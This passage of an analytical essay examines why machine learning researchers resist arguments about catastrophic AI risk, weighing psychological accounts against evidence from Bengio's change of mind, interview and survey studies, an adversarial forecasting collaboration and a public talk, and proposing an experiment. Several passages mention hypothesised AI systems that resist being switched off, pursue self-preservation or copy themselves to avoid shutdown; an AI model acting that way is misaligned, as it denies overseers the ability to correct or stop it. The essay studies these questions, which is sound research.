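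Standing among colleagues matters too. "It is difficult to go against your own church," Bengio said in an interview with Turner, *Humanity faces a 'catastrophic' future if we don't regulate AI*. Scientists may overestimate the harm to their standing. *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists* reports a survey in which they expected a failed replication to harm their own reputation more than someone else's. But doubting a whole field is a bigger step than admitting that one finding was wrong, so the result may not apply to it.

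Finally, many researchers earn their income from AI. Alcohol research shows how hard it is to tell what money does to people's judgment. *The Views of Researchers on the Alcohol Industry's Involvement in Science* describes interviews in which people who had worked with the industry thought individuals could manage the risk of bias, while people who had refused to thought the conflict of interest was inherent. One of those who had refused asked how to trust colleagues who deluded themselves about it. The money may have changed some people's views, or people who worried less about bias may have been more willing to take it.

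### How Yoshua Bengio changed his mind

The strongest first-person case for identity protection is Bengio's August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote it partly in response to a BBC headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work, which he says he never said. He had said that the situation is emotionally challenging for people who have built their career and identity around bringing something good to society.

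Bengio first encountered a serious version of the argument when he read a draft of *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell about keeping control of advanced AI. He understood Russell's reasoning but had not "fully digested" what it meant for his own career. Human-level AI seemed decades or centuries away, and he kept feeling good about his work, "somehow looking the other way". It did not occur to him that some code should perhaps not be public.

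When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, he immediately looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, its abilities impressed him more than its failures reassured him. GPT-4 was then better at deliberate reasoning, which he had thought was missing and had spent years trying to add. He cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence. In spring 2023 he signed an open letter asking for caution about systems more powerful than GPT-4. After reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable.

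Parts of this story fit identity protection well. Bengio accepted an argument but did nothing about it for several years. He writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something destructive, and that human nature leads people to brush such thoughts aside or take comfort in reassuring arguments.

However, the rival account better explains why Bengio changed his mind. The danger had seemed far off to him, which was an honest reason not to worry. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were evidence that it was closer, and he changed his view within months, although he had as much to lose as almost anyone. His search for ChatGPT's failures also looks like the start of the backfire mechanism, but he didn't end up surer of his old view.

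Bengio's reason about timing may itself have been an excuse. According to the summary of his April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, he changed his mind because he could no longer "hide behind the thought" that serious risks were far in the future. His essay isn't enough to establish whether he was hiding, because he wrote it from memory after he had become an advocate.

Comparing Bengio with his fellow prizewinners doesn't settle the question either. Geoffrey Hinton separately reached a similar conclusion and left Google to speak about it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, saw the same systems and did not reach that conclusion. In the 2024 essay *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, Bengio calls LeCun a friend whose views on some of these issues are very different from his own. All three built their reputations on the same technology,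 so the worth of their past work cannot explain why they disagree.

### Who should resist, and what should move them

The table shows what each account implies for a talk to ML researchers. The last column gives a result that would be hard for that account to explain.

| Account | Who resists most | What matters in the message | Effect of repeated talks | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
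| Backfire | Well-informed sceptics with strong feelings | A detailed attack on their view | Views harden further | These sceptics end up less sceptical than a comparison group |
| Reactance | Researchers used to choosing projects and releasing models freely | Demands to stop or restrict work | More irritation if talks follow closely, though the theory is unclear | A demand to stop causes no more anger or resistance than the same talk without it |
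| Identity protection | Researchers whose careers and friendships centre on building more capable AI | What it implies about the group, and who says it | Little change until respected colleagues change | These researchers move as far as uninvolved experts who began with the same beliefs |
| Rival account | Researchers who have heard the argument before, distrust the speaker or hold strong contrary evidence | How strong and new the evidence is | Small gains from new evidence, which partly fade | Sceptics harden after a strong case from a speaker they trust |

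If the backfire account is right, machine learning researchers should be one of the worst possible audiences, because few people can think up objections to a claim about AI as fast as those who build it. But if opinion follows the proportion of reasons on each side, it is hard to make a confident sceptic more sceptical. A researcher with nine reasons to dismiss the risk and one to take it seriously would have to think of more than nine new objections for every point the speaker makes to become more sceptical.

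Reactance theory predicts that a professor who publishes everything will resist outreach more than a company employee whose managers choose the projects and keep the models secret, because people feel no reactance over a freedom they never had. If people resist mainly to protect their income, the employee should resist more. An organiser could compare the two groups, as long as the analysis accounted for what they believed beforehand.

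Reactance theory predicts more trouble from a call to stop training larger models than from a risk estimate. But the call also threatens researchers' income and the worth of their work, so identity protection predicts the same. Two other messages would separate the theories better:

- A speaker could propose that every new model must wait for an outside review before release. This restricts researchers' freedom but hardly reflects on what they have already done.
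- A speaker could tell researchers that their best-known papers made the world more dangerous, and that what they do next is entirely up to them. This leaves their freedom alone and attacks the worth of their work.

Reactance theory predicts that researchers will resist the review more, while identity-protective cognition predicts that they will resist the criticism more. The rival account predicts that neither will matter much if the evidence is the same.

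Identity protection also requires dismissing the risk to be a sign of membership in the field, as it may once have been. *Facing AI extinction* (2023), an article in *New Scientist*, says that by 2012 most AI researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they succeeded, and that they were too quick to dismiss worried outsiders as ignorant and their worries as science fiction. By 2024 Bengio thought that people no longer systematically ridiculed extreme risks. If resistance came from loyalty, it should have weakened as famous colleagues changed sides, and it should remain strongest in departments where people still laugh at the idea. But AI systems also improved over those years, so the rival account predicts weaker resistance too. Comparing departments at one time would therefore be more informative than comparing years.

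Both accounts also predict that senior researchers will be harder to persuade, but for different reasons. A senior researcher may be protecting a reputation, or may know more reasons to doubt the argument. Gates (2022), in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, suggests that people with established careers have more settled views and resist change more, and that an interviewer may need to be "in-group" to be heard. To tell which explanation applies, a study would have to compare senior and junior researchers who start with the same beliefs.

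### Sorting the argument into technical and social claims

The results for judges suggest that professional training keeps people's values from influencing how they answer the questions their field has taught them to answer, but not how they answer others. A talk about AI risk raises both kinds of question. In his FAQ, Bengio breaks the argument into four statements and invites experts to give each a probability. He assumes in all four that society doesn't change its rules first. He uses "misaligned" to mean that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend.

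| Step | What it depends on | Expected division by values |
|---|---|---|
| A. Within ten years, we will know how to build superhuman AI at a cost that a midsize company can afford | Technology and its price | Small |
| B. If so, someone will deliberately tell such a system to do something catastrophic | Human motives | Large |
| C. If A holds, someone will instruct a system in a way that makes it autonomous and dangerously misaligned | How systems learn, and how careful people are | Small on the first, large on the second |
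| D. Even then, existing defences will protect us | Security, institutions and politics | Large |
| Society should therefore limit access to such systems | Values and politics | Largest |

The last row is not one of the four statements, but it is the conclusion many speakers want their audience to reach.

Bengio combines the four probabilities like this:

risk = *P*(A) × [1 − (1 − *P*(B)) × (1 − *P*(C))] × (1 − *P*(D))

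The part in square brackets is the chance that B or C happens. Suppose two researchers, Clara and David, agree about the technology. Both put A at 50% and C at 40%. Clara trusts people and institutions, so she puts B at 10% and D at 99%. David does not, so he puts B at 90% and D at 50%.

- Clara's risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.6) × 0.01 = 0.23%
- David's risk is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1 × 0.6) × 0.5 = 23.5%

Their estimates differ a hundredfold, although they agree about everything their training covers. An hour-long talk on how neural networks learn would not bring their estimates any closer. The formula also shows why ChatGPT could matter so much to someone who had known the argument for years. If a researcher raises A from 2% to 50% and changes nothing else, the estimated risk becomes 25 times larger.

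The sorting may be too favorable to step A. Professional judgment depends on past cases, and nobody has experience with superhuman AI. Bengio notes that AI researchers are used to controlled experiments, while judging the future of AI is closer to how social scientists reason. He also says most AI researchers, himself included, had expected abilities like ChatGPT's to be decades away. Values should therefore divide researchers least over what a current system can do, more over forecasts, and most over politics.

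Some evidence from nanotechnology, which uses extremely small particles and structures, points the same way. *Scientists versus Regulators* (Beaudrie, Satterfield and colleagues, 2014) reports a survey of 404 American and Canadian experts in the field. Their preferences about regulation and their views on the risks of other technologies both predicted how risky they thought nanotechnology was. But the risk judgments could have caused the preferences, since someone who sees a danger has reason to want rules.

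Scientific training can also lead researchers to dismiss a risk for reasons unrelated to values or defensiveness. Bengio quotes the physicist Leo Szilard on a disagreement with Enrico Fermi in 1939 about whether a nuclear chain reaction was possible. Fermi, who put the chance at about 10%, thought the conservative thing was to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take precautions. A scientist who has learned never to claim more than the evidence supports may side with Fermi out of habit. If that is why ML researchers dismiss the risk, those with little at stake will dismiss it as readily as those with a lot.

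### When identity becomes an excuse

An organiser who blames a talk's failure on the audience's identity doesn't have to ask whether the talk was any good. *5 psychological reasons for dismissing x risks from AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, shows how easily this happens. It acknowledges that the subject is so complex that it is sometimes hard to tell who is right, but then explains the psychology of only one side.

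Sceptics do have reasons, and Bengio's FAQ includes several, such as that current AI lacks fundamental pieces, that solving one research problem often reveals another behind it, and that nobody could have written airline safety rules before the Wright brothers. He agrees with parts of these objections and answers the rest. Some researchers may be unconvinced because they find his answers weak. Others may never have heard the argument for AI risk properly. *Facing AI extinction* says AI researchers are often ignorant of it, although a commenter on Gates's transcripts thought many knew it well. An organiser can check whether people know the argument by asking them to state it before they judge it.

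People who build something may consider it safe because of what they know, and not only to protect themselves. In the nanotechnology survey, 61% of the scientists and engineers who develop the materials said that the benefits greatly exceed the risks, compared with 44% of those who study health and safety and 28% of regulators. But 85% of the developers came only from the physical sciences, compared with 14% of the safety researchers and 6% of the regulators, so the groups differed in what they knew as well as in what they had to defend.

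If experienced researchers worry less than the public about their field's risks, that doesn't show that their careers have made them defensive. In *Perception of low dose radiation risks among radiation researchers in Korea*, 55% of the public agreed that a dose of several microsieverts might harm their health, compared with 36% of researchers with less than a year's experience and 5% of those with at least eleven years. Several microsieverts is roughly what everyone receives from natural sources in a day, so the experienced researchers probably just knew more.

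An experimenter could test whether ML researchers are defending themselves or responding to a weak argument by giving the argument to engineers and statisticians outside AI who can follow it. If they find it just as weak, identity isn't needed to explain the researchers' reaction. If they find it stronger, the ML researchers may be defensive or may know something the others don't. Swapping the conclusion, as Kahan and colleagues did with the parties in their legal cases, would help separate these possibilities. Half the researchers would read a study concluding that an AI system is hard to control, and half would read one with the same methods and the opposite conclusion. People with strong prior beliefs would still have a legitimate reason to rate the two differently, so the experimenter would also need to affirm the value of the field to some of the researchers before they read the study,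 as Nauroth and colleagues did with gamers, and see whether the gap in ratings shrank.

### A theory that can explain every outcome

Identity protection can also fit any reaction. If Bengio had dismissed the risk, someone could have said he was protecting his life's work. He accepted it, but someone could still say that a famous and secure professor had less to fear, or that he gained a new role as the field's conscience. In January 2026 he told Goldman (2026), a reporter at *Fortune*, that his new research had made him more optimistic about AI safety "by a big margin". That looks open-minded, since he had become known for his warnings, but it also suits him, because the hope rests on his own method for building honest AI, and his organisation, LawZero, needs far more than the roughly $35 million it has raised.

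Testing the theory requires predictions that people write down beforehand, as in McDiarmid's study of psychologists. Before the new results were public, some participants read how a replication would work and said what they would believe if it found each of six possible effects. When the evidence went against a finding, they had predicted an average confidence of 31% and ended at 28%. When the evidence supported a finding, they had predicted 70% and ended at 80%. They moved slightly further than they had predicted, whereas defensiveness would have made them move less.

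The same could work with ML researchers. They could say now how their estimate of the risk would change if, for example, an AI system completed a month-long research project without help by a certain date. Identity protection predicts that, when that date comes, those with the most at stake will change their estimates less than they said they would and will find faults in the evidence that they hadn't mentioned earlier. The organiser would have to name those people in advance too.

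### The stakes of safety researchers

What identity-protective cognition implies about people who build AI also applies to people who warn about it. Safety researchers' salaries and friendships depend on the danger being real, and they think of their work as protecting humanity. If the danger turned out to be small, many would lose much of what gives their careers meaning. *Why smart people make weak arguments*, a blog post by the academic joshdmay, argues that incentives mislead critics of AI as well as its builders, although its main targets are intellectuals and artists whose livelihoods the technology threatens. Bengio asks people with strong positions on both sides, including himself, to examine the emotions behind their certainty.

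Safety researchers can reply that they have motives in the other direction too. Many of them like technology and would be glad to see advanced AI cure diseases. Bengio writes in the FAQ that he would like to be convinced that we need not worry. They can also say that worry led them to their careers, not the reverse. That is plausible, but ML has a similar selection effect, since people who find the warnings convincing may leave the field or never enter it. A survey that followed students for ten years could show how much of the disagreement existed before they had careers to protect.

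Safety researchers should also take the tests proposed for their critics. They could rate the studies with swapped conclusions and state in advance what would lower their risk estimates, such as several years in which more capable systems showed no sign of resisting control. If they resisted reassuring evidence as much as ML researchers resisted alarming evidence, a speaker could no longer use identity to explain only the audience's side of the disagreement. If both groups changed their views in line with the evidence, as the psychologists did, identity would explain little of the disagreement.

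## How machine learning researchers responded when given the arguments

The most direct evidence comes from four projects between 2022 and 2026. Each presented arguments about catastrophic risk from AI to researchers, or to an audience that resembled them, and then asked for their views. None of the projects combined sceptical ML researchers, a comparison group and a large sample, so they cannot establish whether the arguments harden opinion. They do make some of the explanations less plausible, and their weaknesses show what a better experiment would need.

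### What 97 researchers remembered months later

Vael Gates interviewed 97 AI researchers in February and March 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Gates chose 92 from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine learning conferences, and found the other five through informal recommendations. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and centred on two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from switching them off or limiting them.

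The researchers were divided over both arguments. Some who rejected the first thought that engineers would solve the problem during normal development, or that testing would catch faults before release. Others pointed out that people don't share each other's goals perfectly either. These objections are about AI, and a speaker can try to answer them. But people can also use respectable objections to defend their careers, so the objections alone don't rule out identity protection.

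Five to six months later Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of those who answered, 51% said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% said it had led them to do something new at work. None of that 15% had told Gates during the interview that they might work on AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. What people say at the end of a conversation may therefore not predict what they do next very well.

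These numbers are encouraging for anyone who talks to researchers, but they measure self-reported change, which people often misjudge. The question about lasting effects allowed only yes or no, so a researcher who came away thinking the arguments were even weaker than expected could truthfully answer yes. Because Gates had conducted the interviews and sent the emails, some people may also have said yes to be polite.

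During the interviews, 24 of the 58 people who gave an answer (41%) said they had changed their minds about something. Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed, and asked the question regularly only in later interviews. If none of the other 39 interviewees changed their minds, the share is 25%. People who reported a change during the interview were more likely to report a lasting effect months later, but both answers were self-reports, so their agreement doesn't show that the change was real.

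The transcripts contain some evidence that doesn't depend on memory. At some point in the conversation, 30 people said human-level AI would never happen, and nine of them also estimated when it might. Gates checked four of those nine and found that the estimate came later, which suggests they had reconsidered. They may also have been thinking of a different kind of system by then, since Gates defined the term loosely.

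Ninety-five per cent of the people Gates contacted wrote back, so few can have been furious. This is some evidence that most would listen again, but answering an email takes less effort than attending a talk, and these people had already agreed to one long conversation.

Gates also found that researchers who rejected the arguments had, on average, a lower h-index (a measure based on how many widely cited papers someone has written) than those who accepted them. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic, with a correlation of 0.37 among 67 people. Age and working in industry instead of academia made little difference. If people mainly resist to protect their standing in the field, those with the most standing should have resisted most, but they did not. This evidence is weak, however, because Gates examined dozens of relationships without correcting for chance findings.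 It also doesn't show whether the arguments changed anyone's mind.

The clearest pattern was that researchers who accepted the arguments nearly always expected human-level AI to arrive eventually. The rival account easily explains this, because someone who thinks such systems will never exist has no reason to worry about controlling them. But an identity-protective researcher could also use distant timelines as an excuse for dismissing the arguments, as Bengio later suspected he had done.

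### Four readings and 87 finishers

Unlike the interviews, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) used random assignment. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, and 111 responded. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. They rated nine statements from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", read a short passage, and rated the statements again.

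Each person read one of four passages, chosen at random:

- an excerpt in which Stuart Russell summarises the fear that AI systems will not do what people want
- Bill Joy's well-known warning about technology, which is mostly about technologies other than AI
- a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a *WIRED* article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentions neither human-level AI nor existential risk and served as the baseline

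After reading the passages, participants agreed slightly less that catastrophic risks "are generally overstated" and slightly more that technical researchers should be concerned about them. Neither shift was statistically significant, and very different passages had similar effects. Field suggests that the participants had firm worldviews, and that they may have been defensive and found it hard to update their beliefs.

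The experiment was too small to support that explanation, or to rule it out. Only 87 people got past the reading to the final part of the survey, which makes about 22 per passage if they were evenly split. The smallest difference that a study with *n* people in each of two groups has an 80% chance of detecting is roughly

*d* = 2.8 × √(2 ÷ *n*)

in SDs. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96, for the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84, for the 80% chance of detection. With 22 people per group, *d* is about 0.85. The table shows how this compares with other sample sizes.

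| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest effect it would reliably detect |
|---|---|---|
| One of Field's passages against another | 22 | 0.85 SD |
| Field's three warnings together against the baseline | 65 and 22 | 0.7 SD |
| A study designed to detect a fairly small effect | 390 | 0.2 SD |
| A study designed to detect Coppock's typical effect | 1,570 | 0.1 SD |

Answers to the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated had an SD of 1.19 points, so an effect of 0.85 SD is about one point on a five-point scale. Coppock's typical effect would be about an eighth of a point. Field asked people the same questions before and after the reading, which makes smaller effects detectable. If each person's two answers correlate at 0.7, the smallest detectable effect falls from 0.85 to about 0.6 SD, still six times the typical effect. The readings could have persuaded people as much as an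 ordinary newspaper article does, or made them more opposed by the same amount, and Field would probably have missed it.

Some participants explained in written comments why they were unmoved. One complained that the passage offered "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events". Another objected that the writer drew conclusions from a trend line, and pointed out that a trend in transistor size could not continue for ever. Both sound annoyed, but both give a reason, so either could have been reading defensively or carefully.

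### Whether unfamiliarity explains the scepticism

Field also asked how well people knew some basic ideas in AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that AI systems with very different goals would pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew the idea well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. (The abstract describes the 21% as everyone who had heard of the idea, but the detailed results don't support that.)

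People who knew less about the research were less worried. Of those who knew little about scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people), 41% agreed that we can always just turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 15% of those who knew it well or fairly well. Field concludes that some of the scepticism may come from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with its premises.

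If that is right, outreach should mostly consist of explanation. But people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety, so the worry may have come first. The sample also included safety researchers, who know their own field's terms and whose average agreement that catastrophic risks are overstated was 1.57 out of 5, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and rejecting that statement was only 0.23 across the whole sample, and a handful of safety researchers could account for much of it.

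People can also accept an idea without knowing its name. Just over half of the participants agreed that advanced AI systems would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is close to the thesis called instrumental convergence.

The answers depended heavily on the question. Although 43% of participants agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both. Someone who told an organiser that the talk exaggerated the danger could easily be in that group and still think researchers should be concerned.

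Researchers also seem to know more about the subject than they used to. Of the researchers Gates interviewed in 2022, 41% had heard of AI alignment, while 70% of the academics in Field's later survey knew at least a little about the alignment problem. The two samples are not strictly comparable, but fewer listeners today are probably hearing the argument for the first time.

### Sceptics who spent 80 hours on the argument

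The best test of whether familiarity with the arguments is enough to change people's minds comes from a study whose participants were mostly not ML researchers. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how, in 2022, the study brought together specialists and "superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of accurate predictions. The specialists were more pessimistic, especially about AI. The two groups discussed the risks for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, but neither materially changed the other's views.

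Critics replied that the superforecasters had not had enough time with the arguments, or had not met people who could make the case well. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe a follow-up in April and May 2023 that addressed both complaints. (This is Josh Rosenberg, not the Rosenberg who writes about reactance.) They recruited 11 sceptics, nine superforecasters and two specialists, and 11 people concerned about AI, mostly researchers who worked on safety or knew a lot about AI.

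The project was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Participants met every two weeks in pairs, one from each side, usually with a moderator, and summarised each other's views. They also argued on an online forum, and most of the sceptics attended sessions with outside AI risk experts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

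Everyone estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The sceptics' median estimate rose slightly and their mean fell slightly, so whether they moved towards the other side depends on the average used. Five of them raised their estimates and four lowered them. (A sixth apparent increase only corrected a typing error.) There was no comparison group and GPT-4 had just come out, so the four decreases don't show that the arguments hardened anyone's views. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they had done so because governments and the public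 were beginning to take the risk seriously, so those three decreases can't be attributed to the sceptics' arguments.

Measuring the changes in percentage points makes the sceptics look more stubborn than they were. The concerned group's median fell by 5 points, while the sceptics' median rose by 0.02 points. In odds, the concerned group's median fell by a quarter, from 1:3 to 1:4, and the sceptics' rose by about a fifth. Both changes are small, and with 11 people on each side, neither is reliable.

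A sceptic who changes their estimate only slightly isn't necessarily closed-minded. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that someone who puts the risk at 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later putting it above 1%. A 10% chance of moving to 1% already averages out to 0.1%, even if the estimate falls to zero in every other case. Someone at 25% has much more room to move in both directions.

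When asked for the other side's best arguments, each group also gave roughly the ones that side gave for itself. Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore can't explain these sceptics' low estimates, which is a reason to doubt that explaining the basic concepts would remove most researchers' scepticism.

It is also hard to attribute the sceptics' resistance to a career in AI, since nine of the 11 were generalist forecasters. This weakens the case that ML researchers reject the same arguments to protect their identity, because people without an AI career to protect reject them too. Identity protection could still be part of the explanation, since Rosenberg and colleagues chose the sceptics because they had already put the risk of extinction below 1%, and ML researchers might be sceptical for different reasons.

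Forecasters also have professional habits. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly and distrusted arguments that needed several theoretical steps. The concerned participants gave such arguments more weight, and often started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species, humans, had led to the extinction of many others. These habits could explain part of the difference, since forecasters learn to look first at how often similar things have happened, and this case has no close precedent.

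The sceptics and the concerned participants disagreed less than the headline numbers suggest, and mainly about timing. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. For a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% among sceptics and 40% among the concerned. The median date for AI displacing humans as the main force that determines the future was 2045 among the concerned and 2450 among sceptics.

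Both groups also forecast how they would react to specific events before 2030. One of the most useful events would be for an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities to find that a system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. The sceptics expected such demonstrations to change their views far more than theory did. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning whether this had happened would on average reduce the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant only from 22.7 to about 21.5 points. Because participants recorded their forecasts, researchers can check in 2030 whether anyone's views changed less than they predicted, as McDiarmid did with psychologists.

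Both groups also thought that they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. Identity protection predicts this, since a belief that friends have adopted is safe to hold. However, the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, thinks it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of important new evidence. The finding is consistent with both explanations.

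Participants showed little sign of reactance. Seven of the 11 sceptics were satisfied or very satisfied with the concerned group and only one was dissatisfied, although moderators had to step in a few times when discussions became combative. Everyone had volunteered and could be paid for up to ten hours a week, so they had less reason than most people to feel pressured.

Weeks of arguing with an opponent often don't change people's minds much on subjects other than AI either. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, a study of scholars who had taken part in adversarial collaborations, about 34% reported that they or their opponent had changed their beliefs, 24% reported no change, and about 41% gave more complicated answers. Scholars rarely abandoned their original theory. The small changes of mind in the AI project therefore don't need an explanation specific to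 AI.

### The most familiar listeners at a public talk

Only one of the four projects resembles the talk an organiser would give. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes before the audience asked their own questions.

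About 180 people attended the Harvard event, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after questionnaires of 89 of them. Among these 89, the average estimate of the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The audience was not sceptical to begin with. By comparison, AI researchers gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on a similar question in a large 2023 survey, though that question, unlike the Harvard one, did not ask them to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded.

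The table shows how people's estimates changed according to how much they had previously heard or read about the arguments.

| Previous familiarity | People | Raised estimate | No change | Lowered estimate | Average change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 |

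The apparent hardening among experts in the last row comes from two of ten people, who each went down by about one answer category. The other eight didn't move. If the talk had no tendency to move experts either way, two people who moved would both go down a quarter of the time, so no result with only two people moving could be statistically significant.

The experts are not clearly different from the people who had heard a great deal, 22% of whom raised their estimates. If experts were just as likely to do so, there would still be about an 8% chance that none of ten did. Kestin and Soares also asked people to describe their own familiarity only after the event, so someone the talk had failed to impress might have been more likely to claim expertise. "Expert" here means someone who knows the arguments about AI risk, not someone who builds AI.

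The rest of the table is more informative, because it shows smaller changes among people who had already heard more of the arguments. The rival account predicts this, since a familiar argument contains less new evidence. But there was no comparison group, and the speaker and moderator analysed their own event. People who had just heard an impassioned talk may have felt pressure to report more concern, and newcomers may have felt it most. Kestin and Soares also suggest that the experts answered as they did because they could make better use of the counterarguments Kestin raised, such as the idea that a system trained on human writing might understand human values better than earlier kinds of AI. If that explanation is right, the experts who lowered their estimates were following the evidence they had heard.

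### An experiment that could separate the accounts

A better study would recruit sceptical ML researchers and randomly vary how they hear the same evidence. It could start with an ordinary survey about the future of AI, recording how likely participants think a catastrophe is, what they work on, how freely they choose their projects, and how much they trust various public figures. Participants should give the chance of catastrophe in a form such as "1 in 1,000", so that the survey captures a sceptic's shift from 0.1% to 0.2%.

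A week later, people who had put the risk at 5% or less would read either an unrelated article or one of eight versions of the same case. The versions would combine three choices:

- **Tone.** The text is respectful about the field, or it is scornful.
- **Messenger.** The author is a well-known ML researcher, or a campaigner from outside the field. Both must really endorse the text, so that nobody is deceived.
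- **Demand.** The text leaves readers to judge for themselves, or it insists that they support a rule delaying every new model until outsiders have reviewed it.

The mildest version is respectful, comes from the ML researcher and contains no demands. If well-informed sceptics who read it end up less worried than those who read the unrelated article, that would strongly support the backfire account, because tone, messenger and demands could hardly explain the difference. Under the rival account, these sceptics should become slightly more worried.

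The demand tests for reactance because the review rule threatens researchers' freedom more than their identity. If reactance is at work, the demand should reduce the arguments' persuasiveness most among people who choose their own projects.

The messenger is the most useful thing to vary when testing for identity protection, but trust complicates the result. A researcher may reasonably believe a colleague more than a campaigner because the colleague knows more about AI. The analysts could use the first survey to find readers who had rated the two authors as equally trustworthy. If the colleague's name still persuades these readers more, especially those whose careers centre on building more capable systems, group loyalty is a better explanation than trust. If the difference disappears, trust explains it.

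The effect of scorn is harder to interpret because scorn can suggest a weak case as well as insult the group. It is still worth including, since it may drive people away without changing their beliefs. Everyone, including those who read the unrelated article, should therefore answer the questions again a month later and receive the same invitation to an online talk.

Such a study would need more people than any of the four projects had. To detect an effect of 0.2 SD, about 390 people would have to read the mildest version and another 390 the unrelated article. The other seven versions would need only about 98 readers each, because every comparison of tone, messenger or demand uses all eight versions. That makes about 1,470 sceptics. Since the median estimate in the 2023 survey was 5%, roughly half the researchers who responded would qualify as sceptics, so the organisers would need about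 2,900 respondents before allowing for dropouts. The 2023 survey had 2,778, so this is ambitious but possible.

Asking people for their views beforehand would nearly halve the sample sizes needed if their answers before and after correlated at 0.7. The organisers should probably keep the larger samples anyway and gain precision, because the explanations differ most in which researchers they expect to resist. Showing that a demand reduces persuasiveness by 0.2 SD more among independent professors than among company employees takes about four times as many people as showing a 0.2 SD reduction overall. If the organisers can't recruit that many, dropping the scornful versions would be better than searching a small sample for subgroup differences.

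The last difficulty is that many people may not respond. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and those who ignore a survey about AI may be the ones who would walk out of a talk. The organisers could offer a much larger payment to a randomly chosen part of their mailing list. If the people who join only for the money start with different views, or react differently to the text, the organisers would know that the volunteers don't represent the rest of the field well.
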